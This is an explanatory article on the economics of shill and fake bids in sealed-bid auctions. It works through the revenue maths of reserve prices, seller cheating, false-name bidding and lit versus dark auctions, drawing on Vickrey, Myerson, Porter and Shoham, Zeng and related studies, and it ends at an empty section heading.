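# Shill Bids and Fake Bids in Sealed-Bid Auctions: When They Pay and When They Backfire

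## Sealed-bid auctions, reserve prices and fake bids

In a sealed-bid auction, each buyer submits a bid without seeing anyone else's. The auctioneer then opens the bids together and follows a rule that everyone knew beforehand to decide who wins and what the winners pay. Governments award public contracts and mining leases this way, and search engines use a version of it to sell advertising space. A fake bid has no separate buyer behind it. Economists call it a shill bid when the seller enters it or has someone else enter it. Auction operators can also make up bids, and real buyers can bid a second time under another name.

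*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the paper by the economist William Vickrey that founded the theory of sealed-bid auctions, already warned about such bids. It advised having a trustworthy third party collect and certify the bids, because a seller could otherwise use a "shill" to put in a late bid just under the top one. But a fake bid can also backfire, because if it beats every real bid, the goods go unsold.

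### Three payment rules

In both first-price and second-price auctions, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. When there are k identical units and each buyer wants only one, the second-price rule extends so that the k highest bidders each get a unit and pay the highest losing bid. Under a posted price, the seller sets a price r without regard to the bids, and any buyer may accept it. A bid is eligible if it is at least r.

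Suppose four buyers bid $10, $8, $5 and $3.

| Rule | Units for sale | Winning bids | Each winner pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Second-price | 1 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Second-price, k = 2 | 2 | $10, $8 | $5 | $10 |
| Posted price, r = $6 | 2 | $10, $8 | $6 | $12 |

The posted price works here because there are as many units as eligible bids. With only one unit, the $10 and $8 bidders would both qualify to buy it at $6, and the seller would need another rule, such as a lottery, to choose between them.

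A seller with plenty of stock who had already seen these bids would charge $8 and sell to two buyers, earning $16. Prices of $10, $5 and $3 would bring in $10, $15 and $12. Computer scientists often compare an auction's revenue with what the best single price, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues do this in *Competitive Auctions* for digital goods, which a seller can copy at almost no cost.

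### What buyers bid

The table treats the bids as fixed, but buyers would bid differently under different rules. Vickrey's model of how they would bid gives each buyer a private value v, the most the item is worth to that buyer. Each buyer knows their own v, and learning the other buyers' values would not change it. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, calls this setting useful for analysis but rare in practice. For instance, it fits badly wherever resale value matters.

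In a second-price auction with private values, a buyer can do no better than bid exactly their value, v. Suppose a buyer values the item at $10. If the best rival bid is $8, a bid of $10 wins and the buyer pays $8. Any other winning bid would also cost $8, and a bid below $8 would lose an item the buyer could have bought for $2 less than its value. If the best rival bid is $12, the buyer can win only by bidding above $12, and would then pay $12 for something worth $10.

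Auction theorists call an auction truthful when bidding your true value, v, is always a best choice, whatever the others do. Goldberg and colleagues prove that an auction with no random element is truthful exactly when the price each buyer faces depends only on the other bids. This also explains why fake bids work. A buyer in a second-price auction can safely reveal v because their own bid cannot raise the price, but the other bids can, and the seller may have placed some of them.

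In a first-price auction, a buyer who bids their full value v gains nothing from winning, so buyers bid less than v, which is called shading. A lower bid increases the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning. Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for n buyers whose values are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, meaning that every value in that range is equally likely. Each buyer bids (n − 1)/n times v.

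To see why, suppose that all the other buyers follow this formula. A bid of b beats a given rival if the rival's value is below nb/(n − 1), which happens with probability nb/(n − 1). The probability of beating all n − 1 rivals is this number raised to the power n − 1. The expected profit is therefore proportional to (v − b)bⁿ⁻¹, which peaks at b = (n − 1)v/n. With two buyers, each bids half their value, and with ten, each bids nine tenths of it.

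Although buyers shade their bids in the first-price auction, it brings in as much on average as the second-price auction. The highest of n uniform values averages n/(n + 1), and the first-price auction brings in (n − 1)/n times that, or (n − 1)/(n + 1). The second-price auction brings in the second-highest value, which also averages (n − 1)/(n + 1). With two buyers, both auctions have an expected revenue (the average over all the values the buyers might have) of 1/3. Second-price revenue varies more from sale to sale, with a variance 2n/(n − 1) times as large. The equality of the averages is a case of the revenue-equivalence theorem, which assumes that every bid comes from a real buyer.

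### Reserve prices and the monopoly price

A seller can do better than 1/3 by setting a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, before the bidding. In a second-price auction with reserve r, the highest bidder wins only if their bid is at least r, and pays the larger of r and the second-highest bid.

*Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Roughgarden, 2016), a set of Stanford lecture notes, starts with a single buyer to work out how high the reserve should be. Let F(r) be the probability that the buyer's value is below r. An offer to sell at price r succeeds with probability 1 − F(r), so its expected revenue is r(1 − F(r)). The price that maximizes this revenue is the monopoly price. If the buyer's value is uniform on 0 to 1, expected revenue is r(1 − r), which peaks at 1/4 when r = 1/2.

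With two such buyers, a reserve of 1/2 raises the expected revenue of the second-price auction from 1/3 to 5/12. A quarter of the time both values are below 1/2, and the seller loses a sale that would have brought in 1/6 on average. Half the time exactly one value is above 1/2, and the winner pays 1/2 instead of an average of 1/4. In the remaining quarter both values are above 1/2 and the reserve changes nothing. The expected gain is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 and the expected loss is 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, for a net gain of 1/12.

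Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no other auction gives the seller higher expected revenue in equilibrium than this one if the distribution of values is regular. A distribution is regular if the virtual value φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) never falls as v rises, where f is the density of values. The uniform distribution is regular because φ(v) = 2v − 1 rises with v, and φ is zero at the monopoly price of 1/2.

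The slope of revenue r(1 − F(r)) is −f(r)φ(r), so with a regular distribution revenue rises until φ reaches zero, at the monopoly price, and never rises after that. When buyers fall into distinct groups, revenue can rise again at higher prices. Suppose a buyer's value is $4 with probability 3/5 and $9 with probability 2/5. A price of $4 earns $4, a price of $5 earns an average of $2, and a price of $9 earns an average of $3.60, so revenue falls past the monopoly price of $4 and then partly recovers.

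For regular distributions, the best reserve is the monopoly price regardless of the number of buyers and, if each buyer wants one unit, regardless of k. Roughgarden describes a 2008 experiment in which Yahoo applied this theory to its search advertisements, which had all had the same 10-cent reserve. Yahoo estimated an optimal reserve for each of about half a million keywords, often 30 or 40 cents, and moved each reserve halfway towards the estimate. Auction revenue rose by several percent.

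### Who places fake bids, and what they know

In a second-price auction, a seller can enter a fake bid to much the same effect as raising the reserve price. How well the seller can choose the amount depends on what they know. A blind seller must place fake bids before seeing the real ones, with only a general idea of what buyers might pay, while an informed seller places them afterwards. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2026) describes one way to become informed on eBay, which is to enter a very high bid through a second account, watch how far the automatic bidding system raises the real buyers' bids, and then retract the high bid. Auction theorists call an auction shill-proof if the seller cannot profit from fake bids, and whether an auction is shill-proof can depend on whether the seller is blind or informed.

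The operator of a sealed-bid auction is best placed to fake a bid, because the operator opens the envelopes. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, found that stamp dealers were using the second-price rule by the 1890s, decades before Vickrey wrote about it. One of them, William P. Brown of New York, explained the rule to customers in 1897 with a lot that drew offers of $1.60, $2 and $10. The $10 bidder would get it for $2.10, one bidding step above the next offer. A dealer who invented an offer just under $10 could have more than quadrupled that price, and the customer could not have detected it from the bill.

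Some operators did cheat. Jeff Purser, who ran stamp auctions in the 1980s, told Lucking-Reiley that he had once charged an elderly customer his full bid on every lot because a bank loan was due. This has the same effect as placing a fake bid just under each real one. Purser's wife objected, he recalculated the invoices, and he decided to leave the business.

A buyer who bids under several names usually knows no more than any other bidder and hopes to win more often or pay less.

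The outcome also depends on what happens if the fake bid wins. Often the seller keeps the item and can offer it again. *Shill Bidding Prevention in Decentralized Auctions Using Smart Contracts* (2025) describes sellers who declare a low reserve to save on listing fees, then "buy back" the item through a shill account if the bidding stays low. In other auctions, a winning fake bid costs money because the platform takes a commission or the rules require burning the payment, which means destroying it so that nobody receives it. A buyer whose extra bid wins must pay for whatever that bid won.

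Fake bids are easy to confuse with some neighbouring practices:

- A false-name bid (or sybil bid) comes from a real buyer who wants the goods, whereas a shill bid comes from the seller's side and aims to make real buyers pay more.
- A bidder cartel is a group of separate buyers who agree not to compete, and any member may break the agreement, whereas one buyer fully controls all of their false names.
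- A secret reserve price is a minimum that the seller does not disclose, and it involves no pretend rival, although *Never Say Never* (2022) points out that a seller can put one into effect through a dummy buyer.

### Counting gains and losses

When a seller's fake bid wins and the seller collects the payment, money moves from one of the seller's pockets to the other. Zeng treats such payments as internal transfers that cancel out, and Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024), in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, likewise define a shill bidder's payoff as the sum of what the real bidders pay. Adding the costs that do not cancel gives a simple rule:

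seller's gain = extra payments from real buyers − sales lost to fake winners − fees and burned payments

In the two-unit auction in the table, the real bids are $10, $8, $5 and $3, and the two winners pay $5 each. If the seller adds a fake bid of s = $7, it becomes the highest losing bid, so both winners pay $7 and the seller gains $4. If the seller adds a fake bid of $9 instead, it wins one of the two units. The $10 bidder now pays $8, which is $3 more than before, but the $8 bidder wins nothing and the seller loses a $5 sale, for a net loss of $2. If the rules also burned the $8 that the fake winner owes, the loss would be $10.

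This calculation counts the unsold unit as worthless. If the seller could sell it the next day for $4, the lost sale would cost only $1 and the $9 fake bid would make a $2 profit. The "extra payments" also include any increase from real buyers bidding higher because they believe they face more competition. A blind seller has to average the whole sum over all the bids that might arrive.

An auctioneer's gain from a fake bid depends on its share of the sale price. According to Lucking-Reiley, a traditional stamp auctioneer typically earned about 25 percent of the price on other people's stamps, so each dollar that a fake bid added was worth about 25 cents to the auctioneer. On stamps the auctioneer owned, it was worth the full dollar.

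For a buyer who bids under false names, the sum is different:

buyer's gain = v × change in the chance of winning − change in the expected price − what the fake bids must pay

Suppose the $10 bidder in the two-unit auction adds a $9 bid under another name. Both bids win, and the highest losing bid is now $8. The buyer would have won anyway, but now pays $3 more for the unit they wanted and $8 for a second unit they have no use for, which leaves them $11 worse off.

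## A seller's fake bid in a second-price auction

Suppose a seller offers one item under the second-price rule, announces no reserve, and enters a fake bid of s before seeing the real bids. If every real bid is below s, the fake bid wins and the item goes unsold. If exactly one real bid is above s, that buyer wins and pays s. If two or more are above s, the fake bid changes nothing. A reserve price of s would have the same result in each case. Adding more fake bids does not help, because only the highest one matters. Zeng treats that bid as the auction's effective reserve.

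Buyers with private values have no reason to bid differently either. A buyer's own bid cannot move s, so bidding v is still the best choice, even for a buyer who is certain that the seller has entered a fake bid. (If the item has a common resale value, a fake bid can also change what buyers think it is worth.)

With two buyers whose values are uniform on 0 to 1, exactly one value is above s with probability 2s(1 − s), and the winner then pays s. Both are above s with probability (1 − s)², and the lower of the two then averages s + (1 − s)/3. Adding up the payments gives the seller's expected revenue:

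revenue = 1/3 + s² − (4/3)s³

Expected revenue is 1/3 when s = 0 and peaks at 5/12 when s = 1/2, the same as with an announced reserve of 1/2. It falls back to 1/3 at s = 3/4, and any higher fake bid earns the seller less than no fake bid would. At s = 0.9, it is only 0.17.

With n buyers, a fake bid of s changes expected revenue by sⁿ − 2n/(n + 1) × sⁿ⁺¹. The best s is still 1/2, but it adds only 1/((n + 1)2ⁿ). With ten buyers this is less than 0.0001, on revenue of about 0.82, because the second-highest real bid is almost always above 1/2 anyway. Setting s too high can still lose much more than that. A fake bid of 0.9 against ten buyers lowers expected revenue by 0.22.

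### Why a second blind fake bid does not help

If the seller has already set a reserve at the monopoly price, a fake bid below the reserve has no effect, and a fake bid above it raises the effective reserve.

Consider raising the effective reserve from s to s + d, where d is tiny. This matters only when all but one of the buyers have values below s. If the remaining buyer's value is above s + d, the seller gains d. If it is between s and s + d, the seller loses a sale at price s. Averaged over all the possible values, the gain per unit of d is

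nF(s)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − F(s) − s f(s))

The part in brackets is the slope of the revenue from a single buyer. If the distribution is regular, this slope is never positive above the monopoly price. The number of buyers affects only the factor in front, so it changes the size of the gain or loss but not its sign.

Komo and colleagues extend this argument to an ascending auction, in which the price rises until one buyer remains. When the price reaches p, the seller learns that the remaining buyers will pay at least p. This rules out values below p but does not change the relative odds of the values above it. If the distribution of values is regular and the opening bid is the monopoly price, the seller therefore never wants to push the price up with a fake bid.

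The argument can fail without regularity. In the earlier example, buyers value the item at $4 (with probability 3/5) or $9, and the monopoly price is $4. With two such buyers and a reserve of $4, the price is $9 only if both have the high value, so expected revenue is $4.80. A fake bid just under $9 loses the sale whenever both buyers have the low value, which happens 36% of the time. Otherwise the item sells for about $9, so expected revenue rises to about $5.76.

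### A seller who sees the bids

If buyers bid their true values, a seller who sees the bids can enter a fake bid just under the highest one. The item always sells, and the winner pays almost their full value. With two buyers whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the higher value averages 2/3, so expected revenue roughly doubles, from 1/3 to almost 2/3.

The table compares the best a seller can do with and without seeing the bids, assuming there is no announced reserve and buyers always bid their values.

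| Buyers | No fake bid | Best blind fake bid | Fake bid just under the top bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.909 |

With n buyers, a seller who sees the bids before placing a fake one gains 1/(n + 1) on average, which is 2ⁿ times the gain from the best fake bid placed without seeing them. A blockchain miner, who sells space for transactions at a single price, can also see the bids before adding a fake one, but can lose money if the fake bid wins.

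The seller's 2/3 is more than the 5/12 that Myerson proved is the most any auction can earn from these buyers in equilibrium. This is possible only because the buyers are not in equilibrium. In an honest auction they would have gained 1/3 between them on average, but the fake bid leaves them with nothing. A buyer who expects the fake bid should bid less than v.

### When buyers expect the cheating

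Porter and Shoham (2004), in *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, worked out how much less buyers bid when the seller might cheat. In their model, the seller cheats with a probability p that all buyers know. A cheating seller sees the bids and charges the winner their full bid, and an honest one charges the second-highest bid. There is no reserve price, and nobody ever catches the seller.

To derive the equilibrium for uniform values, suppose that all the other buyers bid a fixed fraction β of their values, and that a buyer with value v bids b.

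1. The buyer beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (b/β)ⁿ⁻¹.
2. If the buyer wins and the seller cheats, the price is b. If the seller is honest, the price is the highest of n − 1 rival bids that are uniform between 0 and b, which averages (n − 1)b/n.
3. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives an average price of b(n − 1 + p)/n.
4. The expected profit is therefore proportional to bⁿ⁻¹ × (v − b(n − 1 + p)/n), which peaks at b = v(n − 1)/(n − 1 + p).

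The answer does not depend on β, so if every buyer bids this way, none can do better by changing their bid. This matches Porter and Shoham's formula. When p = 0, buyers bid their values, and when p = 1, they bid (n − 1)/n times v, as in a first-price auction.

For a general distribution, Porter and Shoham find that each buyer bids

b(v) = v − ∫₀ᵛ F(x)^((n−1)/p) dx ÷ F(v)^((n−1)/p)

This is the formula for a first-price auction with a different exponent. In a first-price auction, the exponent is the number of rivals, n − 1. A buyer who thinks there is a 50% chance of cheating therefore bids as if in a first-price auction with twice as many rivals. With two buyers and uniform values, that buyer bids 2/3 of v. Averaging the truthful bid v and the first-price bid v/2 would give 3/4 of v, but Porter and Shoham point out that bidding such an average is not an equilibrium.

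With two buyers, the higher bid now averages 2/(3(1 + p)) and the lower one averages 1/(3(1 + p)). The seller collects the higher bid with probability p and the lower one otherwise, so expected revenue is

(2p + 1 − p)/(3(1 + p)) = 1/3

The seller's expected revenue is the same for every p, because buyers lower their bids by just enough to offset the overcharging. This is another case of revenue equivalence, since the buyer with the highest value wins whatever p is.

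Expected revenue is also below the 5/12 that the seller could earn, for every p, by committing to a reserve of 1/2 before the bidding. With that commitment, cheating again adds nothing on average. Without it, seeing the bids makes it harder to hold out for a good price. A blind seller with a fake bid of 1/2 sometimes turns down a top bid of 0.4, and that risk makes buyers with higher values pay at least 1/2. A seller who has seen the top bid of 0.4 would rather take it than get nothing.

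The seller gains only by cheating more often than buyers expect. If two buyers believe that the probability of cheating is q and it is really p, expected revenue is

(1 + p)/(3(1 + q))

A seller who always cheats trusting buyers earns 2/3. An honest seller whom buyers completely distrust earns 1/6, half of what a trusted one would. Porter and Shoham calculate that an honest seller loses a fraction p/(n − 1 + p) of revenue to suspicion. When p = 1/2, this is 33% with two buyers and about 5% with ten. Vickrey suggested having a trustworthy third party hold the bids, and an honest seller could pay up to the lost amount for this service.

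Zeng proves a more general result for sales of a single item. For any equilibrium of an auction in which the seller or buyers use fake bids, there is another auction with the same outcome in which buyers do not learn the number of bidders and those who used fake bids would not gain from them. A seller therefore cannot raise expected revenue by choosing a format that leaves room for fake bids, because the apparent profit comes from assuming that buyers do not respond to them.

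### Why honest sellers might avoid the second-price rule

Rothkopf and Harstad (1995), in *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions*, analyzed what happens when the seller can choose the auction format. In their first model, each seller privately knows how likely they are to have both the chance and the willingness to cheat, while buyers know only how these probabilities vary among sellers. The seller chooses between a first-price auction, where this kind of cheating is unprofitable, and a second-price auction. In equilibrium, only a seller with the highest possible probability of cheating ever chooses the second-price auction.

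This follows from the formula above. A first-price auction with two uniform buyers earns 1/3, so a second-price auction earns more only for sellers whose p is above q, the buyers' estimate of p. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and buyers start with an estimate of 1/2. Sellers with p below 1/2 do better by switching to a first-price auction. The average p among the remaining sellers is 3/4, so buyers raise their estimate to 3/4, and sellers with p below 3/4 leave too. This continues until only sellers who are certain to cheat remain, and they earn 1/3, just as they would in a first-price auction.

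Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn had already suggested in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (1990) that fear of cheating is one important reason sellers seldom use sealed second-price auctions, along with buyers' reluctance to reveal their true values. But fear of cheating did not stop the stamp dealers Lucking-Reiley studied from using the rule for decades. They sold repeatedly to many of the same collectors, so they had reputations to protect, which the first model leaves out.

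### Buyers from different groups

So far, all the buyers have had the same distribution of values. When their distributions differ, a seller who watches an ascending auction can use fake bids to adjust the reserve in response to the bidding, which no single reserve price can do. Graham, Marshall and Richard (1990) studied this case in *Phantom bidding against heterogeneous bidders*, and Lamy (2010) explains this advantage of fake bids in *Upping the ante*.

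For example, suppose a collector's value is uniform on 0 to 1 and a museum's is uniform on 0 to 2. The monopoly price is 1/2 for the collector and 1 for the museum. The seller lets the price rise until one of them drops out. If the museum remains, the seller bids against it up to 1. If the collector remains and the price is still below 1/2, the seller bids up to 1/2.

| Seller's policy | Expected revenue | Buyers' total expected gain |
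|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| Best single reserve (3/4) | 0.557 | 0.385 |
| Fake bids that depend on who remains | 0.604 | 0.292 |

This works even if both buyers know exactly what the seller is doing. The fake bids depend on which buyer is left, not on how much more that buyer would pay, so neither buyer gains by dropping out early. The seller could get the same result by announcing a separate reserve for each buyer. In a sealed-bid auction without such reserves, the seller would have to open the envelopes to find out who had bid highest, and would then also know the top bid and be tempted to charge all of it.

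In this example, moving from the single reserve to fake bids gains the seller 0.047 and costs the buyers twice as much, because the seller now refuses more sales to the museum. But Wang, Dinlersoz and Bag (2000) show in *More on phantom bidding* that switching from a fixed reserve to fake bids can raise or lower the total gain to everyone involved, and that buyers are better off whenever the total rises.

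### Reputation and getting caught

In Rothkopf and Harstad's other model, the seller holds a series of second-price auctions. Buyers assume the seller is honest until they catch the seller cheating, and after that they assume the seller always cheats. A trusted seller who cheats whenever cheating is profitable eventually destroys the trust that the auctions depend on.

Losing buyers' trust may not be enough to deter a seller from cheating. In the example with two uniform buyers, a cheating seller earns 2/3 on average until caught. After that, buyers bid half their values, and the seller, still charging the winner's full bid, earns 1/3 on average, the same as an honest, trusted seller. A seller with no other worries therefore does better by cheating from the start. Deterring cheating requires a further penalty, such as a ban or buyers who stop coming.

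Buyers may also take a long time to discover fake bids. The winner sees one price and cannot tell whether the bid behind it was real. Vickrey proposed showing the winner the second-highest bid, but a fake bid placed under another name would pass that check. A buyer who wins often and always pays exactly their full bid will become suspicious, but a careful seller can set the fake bid slightly below the buyer's.

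Two cases that Lamy describes suggest that discovering fake bids can take years and can depend on someone outside the auction. SnapNames, a large reseller of website names, admitted in 2009 that a former executive had been bidding up prices in some of its auctions since 2005. A journalist exposed one of Britain's top eBay traders, whose ex-wife had been bidding on the items he was selling, and eBay banned the trader for life.

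Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in second-price auctions*, tested how people behave when buyers know that cheating is possible and the seller has no reputation to lose. Each auction had one seller and two buyers, with values between 0 and 100. In one version, the experimenters told everyone the second-price rule, but also that the seller would see both bids and could charge the winner anything up to the winner's own bid. Participants played ten rounds in anonymous groups that changed each round. Other participants played in an honest second-price auction or a first-price auction.

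| Auction | Average bid as a share of value | Predicted share | Average revenue | Predicted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest second-price | 1.01 | 1.00 | 36 | 33 |
| Second-price, seller sets the price | 0.83 | 0.50 | 53 | 33 |
| First-price | 0.74 | 0.50 | 50 | 33 |

Of the 48 sellers who could set the price, 45 overcharged at least once, but only six took the winner's full bid every time. On average, sellers took about 60% of the gap between the two bids. This has the same average effect as cheating 60% of the time, so Porter and Shoham's formula predicts bids of about 0.63 times value. Buyers actually bid 0.83 times value, so they shaded too little, and sellers profited even though buyers had been told about the risk.

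Much of this profit probably comes from buyers' general habit of bidding too high. They also bid well above the prediction in the first-price auction, which earned nearly as much. The revenue difference between the two auctions was not statistically significant in the last five rounds. The written rules also seem to have restrained sellers. When Dianat and Freer ran the auction again without mentioning the second-price rule, sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers lowered their bids to 0.75 of value.

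### Buyers who stay away

The participants in the experiment had to take part. Real buyers can choose, and they often have to spend time or money inspecting an item before they know what it is worth to them. Lamy studies auctions of this kind, in which the seller may secretly hire a shill after the buyers have spent that time or money.

Suppose two buyers with uniform values must each spend 0.1 to attend and learn their value. In an honest auction without a reserve, each expects to gain 1/6, so both attend, and the seller expects 1/3. Once they arrive, a fake bid of 1/2 would add 1/12 to the seller's expected revenue. But if the buyers expect this fake bid, each would gain only 1/12 on average if both attended, which is less than the cost of attending. A buyer attending alone would expect to gain 1/8, which is enough, so only one attends. That buyer pays 1/2 half the time, so the seller expects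 only 1/4. In this example, even a blind fake bid hurts the seller once buyers expect it.

The seller would like to promise not to enter a fake bid, but buyers have no reason to believe it. In Lamy's model, raising the announced reserve can therefore attract more buyers. A seller has a lot to gain from hiring a shill when the reserve is very low but little when it is already close to the monopoly price, so buyers can trust a reserve near that price. If attending is expensive enough, a posted price can earn more than the auction, because the seller cannot use a shill to raise it.

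In principle, the law in many places favors buyers. Lamy notes that a seller who advertises an auction "without reserve" promises to sell to the highest genuine bidder and may not bid. But some courts have been lenient towards sellers who bid to stop an item from selling too cheaply. In simple cases, the seller could do this openly with a reserve price. Lamy argues that fake bids can serve a purpose that a fixed reserve does not when sellers learn more during the sale about what the item is worth to them.

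### Offering an unsold item again

The calculations above treat an unsold item as worthless. If it is worth w to the seller, the best blind fake bid against uniform buyers rises from 1/2 to (1 + w)/2. If the seller can offer the item once more, to two new buyers, that second auction is worth 5/12, so the best fake bid in the first is about 0.71, and expected revenue over both auctions is 0.57. Relisting fees would reduce this.

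A fake bid is less useful if the same buyers come back. A buyer with a value of 0.75 who expects a lower price next week may prefer to wait, and the seller cannot easily rule that price out. Podwol (2015), in *Sequential English auctions*, describes auctioneers who "fish" for an opening bid by calling out lower and lower amounts until somebody bids. Jun and Wolfstetter (2015) describe a Christmas art auction where the auctioneer would sometimes announce, "Just once, I revoke the reserve." A reserve of 1/2, or a fake bid of 1/2 that buyers have learned to expect, earns 5/12 only if buyers believe that the seller will keep the item when the bids are too low.

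## Fake bids that change what other bidders believe

In a second-price auction with private values, buyers do best to bid their values whatever they think of their rivals, so a fake bid works only by setting the price. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a fake bid just below it changes nothing. But buyers in a first-price auction base their bids on how much competition they expect, and a seller can mislead them about that. When nobody is sure what the item is worth, a seller can also mislead buyers about its value.

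### Making an auction look crowded

In a first-price auction without a reserve, two buyers with values uniform on 0 to 1 each bid half their value, and the seller's expected revenue is 1/3. If the seller registers two more bidders under invented names and announces that there are four, buyers who believe the announcement bid three quarters of their values. The higher of the two real values averages 2/3, so expected revenue rises to 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

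The invented bidders can bid zero. They never win, so the seller loses no sales, and the seller needs no information about the buyers' values. With n real buyers and f fake ones, expected revenue is

n/(n + 1) × (n + f − 1)/(n + f)

Average revenue is the average highest value multiplied by the share of their value that buyers bid. With two real buyers, one fake bidder raises revenue from 0.333 to 0.444, and eight raise it to 0.6. With ten real buyers, two fake bidders add only 0.015 to revenue of 0.818, because the buyers already bid nine tenths of their values.

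Even a reserve at the monopoly price, which deters a blind seller in a second-price auction if the distribution is regular, does not remove the temptation here. With a reserve of r, a buyer whose value v is above r bids

((n − 1)v + rⁿ/vⁿ⁻¹)/n

In a first-price auction with two real buyers and a reserve of 1/2, adding two fake bidders raises expected revenue from 0.417 to 0.469. The format is therefore safe only if buyers can trust the number of bidders, although Rothkopf and Harstad treated it as the safe choice for an honest seller.

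### When buyers discount the announced number

A buyer who suspects that some bidders are fake should shade more. Suppose two real buyers turn up two thirds of the time and four turn up the rest of the time. When only two come, the seller adds two fake bidders, so the announced number is always four. Buyers know this policy but not which kind of auction they are in. Auctions with four real buyers are half as common but have twice as many real buyers, so a buyer who has turned up is equally likely to be in either kind.

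To find the best bid, the buyer averages the bids for the two cases, v/2 and 3v/4. The weight on each case is its probability times the chance of winning in that case, which is v against one rival and v³ against three. The result is

v(3v² + 2)/(4(v² + 1))

A buyer with a value close to 0 bids about half that value, because they could win only if there were few rivals. A buyer with a value of 1 bids 5/8, halfway between the bids for the two cases.

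| Real buyers | Share of auctions | Revenue if the seller announces the true number | Revenue if the seller always announces four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.393 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.600 | 0.481 |
| Average | | 0.422 | 0.422 |

The seller gains when few buyers come and loses when many do, and the two effects cancel exactly. The policy is also unstable, because a seller with four real buyers, who now suffers from the buyers' suspicion, would like to announce six or eight. If inventing bidders costs nothing, buyers should eventually ignore the announced number.

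This fits Zeng's general result, described in the previous section, that a seller gains nothing by leaving room for fake bids once buyers expect them.

Some buyers pay for help in judging whether their rivals are real. Lamy describes "buyers' advocates" in Australia, where people often sell houses at open auctions. One of them, the former estate agent David Morrell, ran a company that bid on a client's behalf for a 1% fee. Its staff tried to spot shills, and once they believed no real rival was left, they stopped bidding and negotiated with the seller. They also sometimes bid under several names to influence what the seller believed.

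### Hiding the number of bidders

If announcing the number of bidders invites cheating, the seller could conceal it. Zeng calls an auction lit if it reveals the number and dark if it doesn't, and asks which auctions of each kind remove the incentive to use fake bids.

In Zeng's model, the number of buyers is random and any number is possible. The seller first commits to rules that may depend on the number of bidders. After the buyers arrive, they and the seller each decide how many false identities to create, at no cost. The randomness matters because if everyone knew that exactly five buyers existed, a sixth bidder would expose the fraud, and the seller could promise not to sell whenever the number was wrong. Komo and colleagues assume a fixed number of bidders in their work on private values, so their seller cannot make the auction look more crowded.

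Without fake bids, lit and dark auctions can earn the same expected revenue. Suppose the number of buyers follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model of independent random arrivals) with an average of λ. A buyer who has turned up then expects λ rivals on average. With uniform values and a reserve of r, each buyer in a dark first-price auction bids

v − (1 − e^(−λ(v − r)))/λ

The table shows the bid of a buyer with a value of 0.8 when λ = 3 and the reserve is 1/2.

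| Number of bidders | Bid in a lit auction | Bid in a dark auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.631 | 0.602 |
| 10 | 0.721 | 0.602 |

A seller who adds nine fake bidders to a lit auction with one real buyer raises the price from 0.50 to 0.72. In the dark auction, they have no effect.

Zeng's first theorem extends the lit half of this comparison to optimal lit auctions, meaning those that would earn the highest possible expected revenue if nobody used fake bids. No such auction can deter an informed seller from using fake bids while also guaranteeing that losers pay nothing and no buyer pays more than the item is worth to them. In the first-price auction, deterrence fails because an extra bidder makes everyone bid more.

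The general proof must also cover auctions where losers sometimes receive payments, so a higher winning price may not raise total revenue. Zeng therefore looks at how much of the sale's value the buyers keep. The seller adds one fake bidder who imitates a buyer with a value below the highest real one. The same buyer wins, so the sale creates the same total value. But the buyers now behave as if they had another rival, which leaves them less of that value on average, and the seller collects the difference.

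### Fake bidders in an all-pay auction

The first theorem's guarantee to buyers rules out auctions where losers pay, such as all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays their own bid. Some contests are similar because losers cannot recover their effort.

In the optimal lit all-pay auction with uniform values, buyers with values below 1/2 stay out, and a buyer with value v of at least 1/2 bids ((n − 1)vⁿ + (1/2)ⁿ)/n. The table shows what they bid when the seller announces two, three or four bidders, and what the seller earns if only two are real.

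| Announced bidders | Bid if v = 0.6 | Bid if v = 0.8 | Bid if v = 1 | Expected revenue from two real buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.305 | 0.445 | 0.625 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.383 | 0.708 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.766 | 0.306 |

More rivals make it more likely that a bid is wasted, so all but the buyers with the highest values bid less. A seller who adds fake bidders without seeing the values loses money. A seller who has seen them might profit when both real buyers have values near 1, because such buyers bid more when they expect more rivals. Zeng's definition for lit auctions excludes this case by requiring the seller to choose the number of fake bidders before seeing the values.

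A buyer can use a fake bidder to discourage a rival. Suppose one of two real buyers values the item at 0.6 and registers a second identity that does not bid. The rival sees three bidders and bids as if all three were real. If the first buyer still bids 0.305, the first buyer's chance of winning rises from 0.60 to 0.73, and expected profit rises from 0.055 to 0.135. Zeng compares this to a fraud reported in Chinese civil service exams, in which fake candidates registered to scare off real ones.

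Zeng's second theorem extends this conflict to all optimal lit auctions, none of which can deter both an informed seller and the buyers from using fake identities. The proof considers a fake identity that imitates a buyer with a value below the reserve, so it never wins. To deter its use, the auction must ensure that the identity doesn't raise average revenue when the seller controls it or lower a buyer's average payment when that buyer controls it. Both conditions can hold only if the identity leaves average payments unchanged, and Zeng shows that an auction that maximizes revenue cannot meet this requirement.

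### Why the dark first-price auction survives

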